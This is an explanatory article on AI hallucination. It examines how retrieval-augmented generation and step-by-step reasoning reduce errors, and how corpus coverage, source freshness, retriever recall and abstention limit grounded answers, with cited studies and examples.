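# Retrieval and Reasoning as Remedies for AI Hallucination: How the Coverage and Freshness of Sources Limit Grounded Answers

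## What hallucination is and how retrieval and reasoning are meant to reduce it

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. These models write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the summaries that now appear above many search results. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. When a model states something plausible that is false or unsupported by the evidence it was given, researchers call the statement a hallucination.

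Developers commonly use two remedies for hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Step-by-step reasoning has the model write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Both help, but they rely on assumptions that are easy to overlook. For retrieval, most of these assumptions are about the documents rather than the model.

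### False about the world, or unsupported by the evidence

The definition above combines two things that can occur separately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, so they judge an answer by whether it is true. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

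In the other, older sense, a hallucination is output that the given evidence does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this sense to research on machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarization then extended the term to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. Two related terms are grounding, which means basing an answer on identified evidence that supports it, and faithfulness, which means agreement between an answer and the given evidence, whether or not that evidence is true.

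A search from 2024 shows how far faithfulness to a source can diverge from truth. Google had just launched AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and someone typed in "How many rocks should I eat?" According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a post published after screenshots had spread, hardly any web page takes the question seriously. The overview linked to one of the few pages that addressed it, a satirical piece republished by a geological software provider. An answer that repeats the piece's advice is faithful to the source but false, while "none" would have been true but unsupported by that page. Google also says in the post that the overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'", which is defensible in the rocks case only if hallucinating means departing from the evidence.

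True but unsupported statements are harder to notice. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not mention it, so a reader with only that text cannot verify it.

Such additions are common. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran SimpleQA, a set of about 4,300 short factual questions with known answers, through Google Search. One model graded whether each AI overview was correct, and another graded whether the linked pages supported every claim in it. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. According to the newspaper's article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate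 are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October and February, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

The 39% needs some care because an overview is graded correct if it answers the question, but supported only if every sentence is, so one stray detail is enough to fail it. Oumi could see the fragments that Google cited but not everything Google's model had received, and one of its hand checks of the support grader used only 25 overviews. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. These objections cast more doubt on the measured level than on the rise, since Oumi used the same method both times.

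A similar split appears between models in a test suite from Google. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for long answers that must stay within a supplied document and for factual questions that a model answers from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the questions answered from memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on the answers based on documents (69.0% to 74.2%). A claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little without knowing what the answers were checked against.

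Liu and colleagues want every claim about hallucination to specify what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. In their test case, a model is given the text "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Summarization researchers would probably call that answer a hallucination, while researchers in general question answering would not. Under their scheme, a claim that the chosen reference neither confirms nor refutes is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination. Oumi uses the term more broadly, for any unsupported claim.

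### Errors of knowledge and errors of inference

The right remedy also depends on the cause of the error. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025), a survey of the field, sorts hallucinations by what would fix them. It recommends retrieval for knowledge-based hallucinations, in which the model lacks a fact, holds a wrong one or fails to use relevant information. It recommends reasoning for logic-based hallucinations, in which the model may have the right facts but draws an invalid or inconsistent conclusion from them.

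Kalai and colleagues give examples of an error that reasoning cannot fix and one that it can. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" requires no outside facts, so a search engine would not help, yet DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

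Most errors are harder to place than these. Li and colleagues offer the split as a way to organise the literature, not as a full account of causes, and they add a composite class for tasks in which missing facts and bad steps combine. In one hard case, reported by the Miami Herald, Google was asked what year Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google answered that there was no record of his induction, in an overview that linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among 165 inductees. The survey would define this as an error of knowledge because the model failed to use information it had, although more documents would not have fixed it.

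It is also hard to establish that a model lacks a fact. *HACK* (2025) treats repeated failure as the sign. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 66.0% of a large set of trivia questions correctly in all six attempts and 30.6% in none, leaving only 3.4% in between. That looks like a sharp line between what the model knows and what it doesn't.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew the line differently. They gave models the Wikipedia text in which a fact occurs, cut off just before the answer, and checked whether the models could supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question in that context. By this test, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Without reasoning, the same models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when questions came without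 the surrounding text. This recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four versions of the question correctly, two of them reversed. Still, many apparent gaps in knowledge seem to be failures of recall, and reasoning, which is meant to fix bad inference, also corrects a good part of them. The distinction is therefore more useful for a first guess about which remedy to try than for classifying a particular error.

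### From trained weights to retrieved passages

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without any document. Answering this way is called closed-book. This knowledge stops at the training cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends. If the cutoff is in mid-2023, the training text cannot include the news that Jon Fosse won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can still name a plausible novelist, and in an illustration by Liu and colleagues it answers Haruki Murakami.

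Models can also get facts from before the training cutoff wrong if those facts are rare. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

Retrieval searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and adds relevant text to the model's input without changing the model's weights. The corpus may be anything from one company's files to the indexed web. If a user asks when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum, the system can search the corpus for passages about the house and give them to the model along with the question.

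Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, perhaps a paragraph each, and builds an index of them. A sparse index records which words occur in which passages, much like the index of a book. A dense index turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, many systems first rewrite it as a better search query. If the user has been chatting about Marley and asks about "his house", the rewritten query will include Marley's name.

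The retriever, the component that selects passages, then compares the query with the index and returns the closest matches. A sparse retriever looks for the words "Marley" and "museum", while a dense one may also find a page that describes the house opening to visitors. Li and colleagues report that hybrids of the two often perform better than either alone. Next, a reranker scores the passages against the question and moves the best to the top. The order matters because models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long input. In the most common design, the system pastes the chosen passages into the prompt beside the question. The model reads them and writes its answer, often with links, and some systems then check the answer against the passages.

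Google's AI overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. The overview linked to a Facebook page by Marley's daughter that didn't mention the opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

### The chain of premises behind retrieval

For retrieval to deliver a correct answer, several things have to go right in turn. The corpus has to hold the answer, and the share of questions for which it does is its coverage. What the passage says has to hold at the time the question is about, which is a matter of freshness. The retriever has to surface the passage, and its success rate on questions the corpus can answer is its retrieval recall. Finally, the model has to read the passage correctly. Written as probabilities:

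P(correct) = P(held) × P(current | held) × P(found | held and current) × P(read correctly | held, current and found)

The vertical bar means "given that". Under these definitions the product is exact even if the factors are not independent, provided each factor is measured only on the questions that met all the earlier conditions. Multiplying scores from four unrelated benchmarks can give a result that is too high or too low.

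The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a flawless model reading from a corpus that contains half the answers can get at most half of them right from that corpus. Small shortfalls also compound, so four factors of 95% give a product of only 81%.

In its post about the rocks, Google attributed bad overviews to misread queries, misread language on web pages and a shortage of good information. Those are problems of retrieval, reading and coverage. Google did not list freshness, which may matter in a case the Miami Herald article describes. Late in 2025 a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were "no credible reports" of the death, in an overview directly above a newspaper headline about it. An outsider cannot tell whether an old page, a failed search or a misreading produced that answer.

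When the chain breaks, the system can still avoid a false statement by abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Let C be the product above and *a* the share of broken chains on which the system abstains. Then:

Wrong answers = (1 − C) × (1 − *a*)

Abstentions = (1 − C) × *a*

Models with equal knowledge can abstain at very different rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B, another small open-weight model. Each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The difference is almost entirely due to abstention, since Llama abstained on about 31% of questions and Gemma on under 3%. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to benchmarks, most of which give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores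 higher. This incentive is just as strong when a search returns no clear answer, so retrieval does not remove it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This example compares two systems using invented figures. A RAG system has coverage of 0.95, freshness of 0.95, retrieval recall of 0.90 and a correct-reading rate of 0.95, so it answers about 77% of questions correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). It abstains on 30% of the rest. A closed-book model answers 40% of the questions correctly and abstains on 80% of the rest.

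| Invented system | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 77% | 7% | 16% | 17% |
| Closed-book | 40% | 48% | 12% | 23% |

Retrieval has nearly doubled the number of correct answers, and each answer is somewhat more likely to be correct than before. But users also get more wrong answers in total, because the system now answers many more questions.

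Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, retrieval wins by 61 points to 28. The two systems score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over nine times the credit for a right one. This is close to the penalty of 9 that Kalai and colleagues use for questions a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. To cut its wrong answers to 12% without otherwise improving, the retrieval system would have to abstain on about 47% of its failures instead of 30%.

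The closed-book model in the example abstains unusually often, though. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 specialist questions to models without any tools and told them to abstain unless confident. They define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right, which is 1 − *a* in the notation above (leaving aside partly correct answers). The invented model has a rate of 20%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the more reliable real models, had a rate of 26% but answered only 16% of questions correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. Compared with such a model, the invented retrieval system would give two thirds fewer wrong answers. So retrieval raises the number of wrong answers in the particular case where a model used to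 abstain on what it did not know and now abstains much less.

The shares of correct answers are within the range of real systems from late 2025. The fifteen models that Cheng and colleagues list scored between 60.0% and 83.8% with a search tool, and between 15.8% and 76.4% from memory. The search and memory tests used different sets of questions.

The calculation leaves out correct answers that the model may give from memory when the passages are useless. If the model knew and gave the correct answer in 40% of those cases, the share of correct answers would rise by another 9 points, to 86%. That estimate is probably too high, because the questions a corpus fails to answer are likely to be obscure ones, whose answers models also recall worst, and a stale passage may override a correct answer from memory.

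Using a single abstention rate is also a simplification, because some failures give the model more reason to abstain than others. In the example, the chain fails on about 23% of questions, with missing answers accounting for 5 points, stale passages for just under 5, retrieval misses for 9 and misreadings for 4. A search that returns nothing relevant at least suggests that an answer is unavailable, but a stale passage gives no such hint because it can still be sufficient context, meaning text that yields a definite, plausible answer even if that answer is wrong.

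*KG-Guard* (2026) tested question answering over databases of linked facts and found that models' abstention rate fell to 1–11% when the retrieved data contained a right answer. Of the answers the models then gave, 38–47% were hallucinated. These results suggest that even if the invented system abstained every time the passage was missing, stale and misread passages alone could leave it wrong on about 9% of questions.

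### The matching argument for reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique called chain-of-thought, in which a few worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", lead a model to write out intermediate steps. Developers now also train reasoning models, which do this at length before every answer or whenever the user switches it on. The steps help because the model's earlier output becomes input for what it writes next, so it can solve a problem in parts when it could not solve it in one go. In the letter-counting case, the model receives "DEEPSEEK" as chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and has to spell the word out to produce letters it can count.

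For reasoning to reduce hallucination, the model has to contain the needed facts, the reasoning steps have to bring them out, and the model has to detect its mistakes along the way.

Reasoning alone cannot supply a fact the model does not hold. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves that additional computation without new information cannot raise the ceiling on accuracy. The 95–98% that Calderon and colleagues measured suggests that the ceiling is high for encyclopedic facts. But they took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, and excluded any that change over time. Their result therefore does not support the same conclusion about a company's internal files or last week's news.

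Evidence suggests that reasoning helps models recall facts they have already learned. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off, using mostly simple questions about single facts that didn't need to be broken into parts. Reasoning still raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Part of the gain comes from the model first writing down related facts, which make the right answer easier to reach. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

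The premise that models reliably catch their own mistakes looks the weakest. The model itself generates the related facts that help it recall an answer, and some of them are invented. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-equipped model to check every intermediate fact in every reasoning trace, and found that traces containing a false one were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about chain-of-thought in general, because there is often no independent check on the steps and an early error can carry through to the answer.

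## Coverage: whether the sources contain the answer

Retrieval can give a model the outside evidence that reasoning lacks, but only if a document with the answer exists and reaches the model. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant for a drug dose and gets a vague reply. Perhaps nobody has published a dose for that condition. A guideline may give the dose, but the hospital never added it to the corpus. Or the guideline may be in the corpus, but the retriever ranked other passages above it. The reply is the same in all three cases, but adding documents would help only in the second, and improving the search would help only in the third. The first two cases lower coverage, while the third lowers retrieval recall.

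### Telling the failures apart

To tell them apart, an auditor can send the question to several retrievers that work in different ways, pool the results, and judge whether any passage answers it. If one does and the system did not return it, the retriever failed. If none does, the corpus probably lacks the answer, although every retriever may have missed the same passage. The auditor then has to look outside the corpus, on the web or by asking a specialist. Finding the answer there shows that the corpus lacks a document. If the auditor doesn't find it, the conclusion that nobody has written it down is still provisional, because nobody can search everything.

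*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) applied the pooling test to a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where internet connections are unreliable. The system runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 clinical guideline documents, split into 63,650 passages, and gives the three best passages to a small language model, which writes an answer with citations.

Ren pooled the top 20 passages from each of seven retrievers, including a keyword search, a biomedical retriever and several commercial-grade dense ones. The queries were cases written by nurses in Kenyan primary care, and a large language model graded the passages for relevance from 0 to 6. The pool held a passage with at least some useful content (a grade of 3 or higher) for 96.5% of queries, and one with complete and specific content (5 or higher) for 89.4%. It held only partial material for 7.1% of queries and nothing useful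 for 3.5%.

The strict figure is the better estimate of coverage, since a passage can be useful without containing the answer. It could still be too low if all seven retrievers missed passages that contain the answer, or too high if it counts passages that are on topic but lack the needed facts. Ren warns that passages can be graded as relevant just for being on topic.

Answers were often vague even though coverage was near 90%. One reason is that the small model received only three passages per query, from a pool that could hold 140. On a separate set of 3,185 queries, the deployed retriever placed a complete and specific passage in its top three for 70% of queries, and the best of the seven retrievers did so for only 75%. On the Kenyan cases, the three passages had an average grade of 2.13 out of 6.

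Ren compares two queries about the same pregnant patient. When the query used "severe nausea", the retriever found a section on management, and the answer named three antiemetic drugs and listed the tests to run. When it used "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, the retriever returned the definition section of the same source, a study exercise asking students to find the treatment, and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one. The answer didn't name one either. The corpus held the right section both times, so this is mainly a retriever miss, although Ren uses the pair to argue that the corpus is decisive. The corpus did contribute to the problem by including the study exercise, which took one of only three places in the results.

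The model that reads the passages also limited the answers. A better retriever raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40%, yet the answers still conveyed only about 13% of the key facts that experts expected. A new prompt roughly doubled the share of key facts to 28%, but the same model with the same prompt and no passages reached 33%. So in this system, closing the remaining coverage gap would help some queries a lot but improve the average only a little.

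### Auditing a retriever without relevance labels

Pooling requires someone to grade passages for every test question, and again when the corpus changes. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a less laborious audit built at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The audit looks for evidence that the retriever missed relevant documents, without listing them all. In the paper's example, an assistant answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the main news story. The answer is faithful to both, but the corpus also holds new economic projections, a press conference transcript and recorded dissents.

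The audit first runs the system as usual. A language model then lists the topics that the answer and its passages already cover, along with the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer. It writes five questions about relevant topics missing from the list, each containing one of those names, numbers or dates to keep it on the subject. In the central bank example, one question might be who dissented at that meeting. The system's own retriever searches for documents on the new questions, and a model checks whether each new document adds a topic or repeats a known one. The process repeats until nothing new turns up, for at most three rounds.

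Joshi and colleagues tested this on public benchmarks whose makers had already marked the relevant documents. On MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the marked documents after examining an average of 238 candidates per question. The top 500 results of an ordinary hybrid search contained 77.2%. The table covers only the marked documents that Re:CAP found, and shows what share of them were absent from long lists of ordinary search results.

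| Benchmark | Relevant documents per question | Absent from the keyword top 500 | Absent from the keyword, dense and hybrid top 500s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 2 | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| MuSiQue | 2–4 | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| TREC-COVID | about 493 | 48.0% | 21.2% |

The last column also helps interpret the pooling test. Three pooled retrievers miss little that Re:CAP can find when two documents settle a question, but they miss a lot on a broad medical topic with hundreds of relevant papers. Pooling is therefore a better check on whether an answer is present than on whether a summary is complete. Re:CAP also has trouble with broad topics. On TREC-COVID, it found 22.1% of the relevant documents, slightly fewer than the 24.1% in the keyword top 500.

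Extra documents matter only if they contain something new. Three annotators read 123 of the documents that all three ordinary searches had missed and judged, by majority vote, that 78.9% added relevant information missing from the original answer. A similar check on live traffic found the same for 73.9% of 180 documents. For each question, an audit takes 250 to 500 model calls, which cost $0.59 to $2.05 on the benchmarks, so Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing periodic samples.

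The "retrieval coverage" that Re:CAP measures is retrieval recall. As the paper points out, probing cannot find a topic that the corpus does not contain. Re:CAP can therefore give a good result even when the corpus lacks half of what its users ask about.

### Why a corpus lacks the answer

Building a corpus involves collecting documents and deciding which to keep, and both steps lose answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) measured these losses in a training corpus at Yandex, the Russian search company. The team first found that a small model with web search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The facts were therefore online, and the team wanted to know whether the training corpus lacked the pages or the model had failed to learn from them.

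Only 35% of the top five useful pages that search returned for each benchmark question were in the final version of Yandex's corpus. Yandex had never collected 41% of the pages, and its filters had discarded the other 24%. Training experiments confirmed that adding such pages raised scores.

This is the source of the team's statement that "more than 60%" of the pages were missing. The figure does not mean that 60% of facts were missing, since other pages may state the same fact. It also does not describe a retrieval corpus. The search index contained all of these pages, since search had found them, so if anything the result supports retrieval. Yandex later doubled its raw collection and rebuilt the filters, so the figure describes only the earlier corpus. But anyone who builds a retrieval corpus also collects and filters pages, and can lose some at either step.

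Some of the filtering loss is due to limited compute. At Yandex, a small classifier had been rejecting valuable pages that a larger one accepted, but running the larger one on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex now runs lightweight filters first and the large classifier on about 5% of the corpus, which keeps roughly 95% of the relevant documents.

Such losses affect rarely documented facts most. A retriever needs only one page with the answer, whereas a model may need many repetitions of a fact in its training data to learn it. But if each page had a 35% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a fact on a single page would survive 35% of the time and a fact on five pages 88% of the time. Real pages are not independent, because sites copy one another and one filter can reject all the copies, so repetition helps less than this. Even so, a corpus is most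 likely to lack the answers to obscure questions, for which people most need retrieval.

Other documents exist, but the system cannot or may not search them. Web search cannot reach a company's internal files, and a company's own assistant should not show every file to every employee. Joshi and colleagues advise that even an audit should respect the access rights of the user who asked the question. The system may therefore find an answer for a manager but not for a trainee who asks the same question.

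Newspapers often make their articles available to some AI companies and not others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, and a site states which ones it admits in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the paper cites tests in which those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied.

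Which crawler a site blocks matters for retrieval. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, while OAI-SearchBot builds the index that ChatGPT searches, and a site can block GPTBot but allow OAI-SearchBot. Three other sources measured both kinds of blocking in 2026. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who sell measurements of visibility in AI answers, sampled young software companies in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, gives figures for sites that use Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web.

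| Sites | Source | Refuse AI training | Refuse AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top million, 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 10.6% (GPTBot) | 6.0% (Perplexity's crawler) |
| Top 10,000, November 2026 | AnswerIndex | 16.8% (GPTBot) | 6.7% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| Startups, October 2026 | Mehri and colleagues | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Cloudflare sites, September 2026 | Rijo | 17% | under 1% |

Sites refuse search less often in every row, so headlines about sites "blocking AI" usually overstate the damage to retrieval. Small choices in method also change the result. AnswerIndex first reported that 16.2% of sites refused OAI-SearchBot, because it assumed that the 715 sites that did not show their robots.txt file refused every crawler. It cut the figure to 6.7% after leaving those sites out.

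Which outlets refuse AI crawlers matters more than the average refusal rate. Among 3,668 news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of those with a high rating for factual reporting refused GPTBot, which collects training data, against 3.7% of those with a low rating. Fewer outlets refused ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's request calls for it, so fewer were unavailable for retrieval than for training.

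News publishers have since become stricter. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only approved ones. The Wall Street Journal followed in November, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). Unlike a rule against GPTBot alone, a rule of this type shuts out a new search crawler until the publisher approves it. In October, AI companies promised publishers a single standard instruction to replace separate rules for each crawler, according to *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (CNA, 2026). If this makes blocking easier, more sites may block crawlers.

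Language limits coverage too, because local facts often appear only in local languages, and a system that searches in English will miss them. About half (50.5%) of the million most visited sites are mainly in English, and the next most common languages, Japanese and Spanish, account for about 6% each. These shares do not measure how many questions in a given language lack an answer, because one good encyclopedia can answer many.

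A document can also be in the collection but unsearchable because software cannot read its text. A scanned page is an image until character recognition turns it into words, as Yandex does for PDF and DjVu files. Tables can also lose their row and column labels, without which a dose is meaningless. For the Zanzibar guidelines, Ren used a model that recovers headings and tables from PDFs, split the text at headings instead of page breaks, and attached the section titles to each passage. These steps show where text can get lost, but they don't measure how often that happens.

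### Why retrievers miss what the corpus holds

Retrievers miss some subjects much more than others. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for these blind spots among people, places and things that have an English Wikipedia page, so text about each one existed. They used a related subject as the query for each, such as "Romanesque architecture" for a St. Martin's Church built in that style. They then placed the opening paragraph of the church's page among 799 paragraphs on subjects with no direct link to the query, and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top 50.

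Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for picking 50 of the 800 at random. The test is harsher than ordinary use, because a user who wants the church would normally give its name or town. Still, a simple statistical model could predict fairly well, from a subject's vector alone, how often the retriever would find that subject (correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers).

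Because the misses are predictable, a developer can fix some of them before anyone asks a question. Taghavi and colleagues flag documents that mention hard-to-find subjects and index extra versions that include a short explanation from Wikipedia. Across three benchmarks, this raised a standard 100-point score for how well the top ten results are ranked by an average of 4.5 points.

Most dense retrievers compare a single vector for the question with one for each document, which also puts a mathematical limit on the combinations of documents they can return. If each vector has only two numbers, it can be pictured as a direction on a compass. Suppose four people's profiles point north, east, south and west. The two profiles closest to any question are always neighbours, so if only the people at north and south like chess, no question can return exactly those two. Moving the profiles around doesn't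 help, because four points on a circle have only four neighbouring pairs out of six possible pairs. With a third number in each vector, the four points can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where some question can return any given pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose that a corpus has *n* documents, that every possible set of *k* of them should be the top result for some question, and that the documents in the set must outscore all others by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions *d*, meaning the count of numbers in each vector, must satisfy:

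d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of *k* documents, and vectors have length 1. Because of the margin, questions with different answer sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in *d* dimensions.

With γ = 0.1, a system searching a million documents needs at least 52 dimensions to be able to retrieve every possible set of 10 documents, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The bound therefore matters only for questions that need large, arbitrary combinations of documents, not for simple questions that a few passages can answer. Real users never ask for every combination, and the proof shows that some sets can't be retrieved but doesn't identify which ones.

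The accompanying experiment is more worrying in practice. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all came from the same group of 46, and the questions covered nearly every possible pair. The best dense retrievers struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. Even when they searched only those 46 profiles, their top 20 results still missed some correct ones.

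The proved limit cannot explain this last result. The retrievers had up to 4,096 dimensions, and 12 are enough for 46 profiles when a computer tunes the vectors directly to the test. Real retrievers evidently use their dimensions far less efficiently. A keyword search scored almost perfectly, because the word in the question also appeared in the profile. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword search's score fell by more than 89%, to below that of most dense retrievers. These results are a good reason to combine keyword search with dense retrieval.

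Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 profiles and all the questions at once, made no mistakes. But a model can read only a small part of a large corpus, so it still depends on a retriever to make the first selection.

A single vector also does badly on questions with several parts. In *Covering the Unseen*, Zhang, Jia and Zhu (2026) give the example of asking who was vice president under the president who signed the Voting Rights Act. The question's vector lies close to passages about the signing, so these make up all five passages given to the model. Passages about Hubert Humphrey, the answer, rank too low to be included. In their experiments, the top 200 results contained the needed evidence for roughly 89–94% of questions, so most of the loss came from keeping only five. Splitting the question into parts and choosing passages that serve each part raised the share of exactly correct answers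 by about 7 points. According to *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026), training contributes to the crowding because retrievers are trained to rank each passage by its own relevance, which favours passages that repeat the same facts.

### Whether searching the whole web closes the gap

Searching the whole web instead of a curated collection is a strong option for general questions. Yandex's small model with search beat its larger rival, and no organisation could assemble a collection that anticipates everything people ask a chatbot. But web search reaches only the pages that a crawler could download and an index kept, and it doesn't cover private files.

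A wider search also returns more text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. The Alice AI Team measured the effect by asking a model factual questions with and without such documents. Adding the documents reduced scores by 30–40%. The model had been trained on long inputs that always contained the answer. When the team added training examples with irrelevant documents, the loss fell to 10%, so the harm depends partly on how the model is trained.

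The study exercise among the Zanzibar guidelines shows that curation does not guarantee clean results either. A narrow corpus also produces noise when questions fall outside its subject. When Ren tested an earlier version of the system on 23,241 multiple-choice questions, many of them from general medicine, adding passages from the maternal health corpus lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.9%.

Suppose a curated corpus has coverage of 80% and retrieval recall of 90%, so it delivers the answer for 72% of questions. A web search with coverage of 95% does better if its recall is above about 76%. If noise in the web results also makes the model misread 10% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, the search needs recall above about 84%. If the model misreads 30% of them, the web search does worse even with perfect recall. Yandex's losses come from documents that don't contain the answer,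 so they are only a rough guide to how much noise hurts accuracy when the answer is present.

Another advantage of the curated corpus is that people can inspect it. Each citation in the Zanzibar system leads to a page in a fixed version of a known document, and Ren can delete the study exercise. Nobody can review the web this way, and Google's users got the satirical advice about eating rocks from a page that no curator of a geology collection would have kept. The midwives' corpus already has strict coverage of 89%, so the web could add at most 11 points, which is too little to justify unvetted sources and a need for the internet. For a general chatbot, the added coverage outweighs these drawbacks.

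A system could also search its curated corpus first and turn to the web only when that fails. It would have to detect the failure, and the retriever's similarity scores are a weak signal of it. In Ren's tests, the score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The strictest cutoff Ren tried discarded about three quarters of the passages with complete and specific content, and most of the passages it kept lacked such content.

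## Missing evidence and the decision not to answer

Similarity scores are a poor guide to whether a search has failed, so a system has to check whether the passages it retrieved answer the question. If they don't, it can search again, answer from memory or abstain. Abstaining correctly requires both a clear standard for when passages are good enough and a model that follows it. Researchers have a workable standard, but even recent models often answer when the evidence is missing.

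### What makes context sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without reference to the correct answer. Passages are sufficient for a question if and only if the information in them makes some answer plausible. A plausible answer must be of the kind the question asks for, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The passages must also support a definite answer, so they are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

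Some questions require combining facts. Suppose someone asks where Bob was born, and a passage says only that his mother was born in New York. The context is insufficient, because a reader should not assume a connection that the passage does not state. If the passage adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context becomes sufficient, even though no single sentence states Bob's birthplace.

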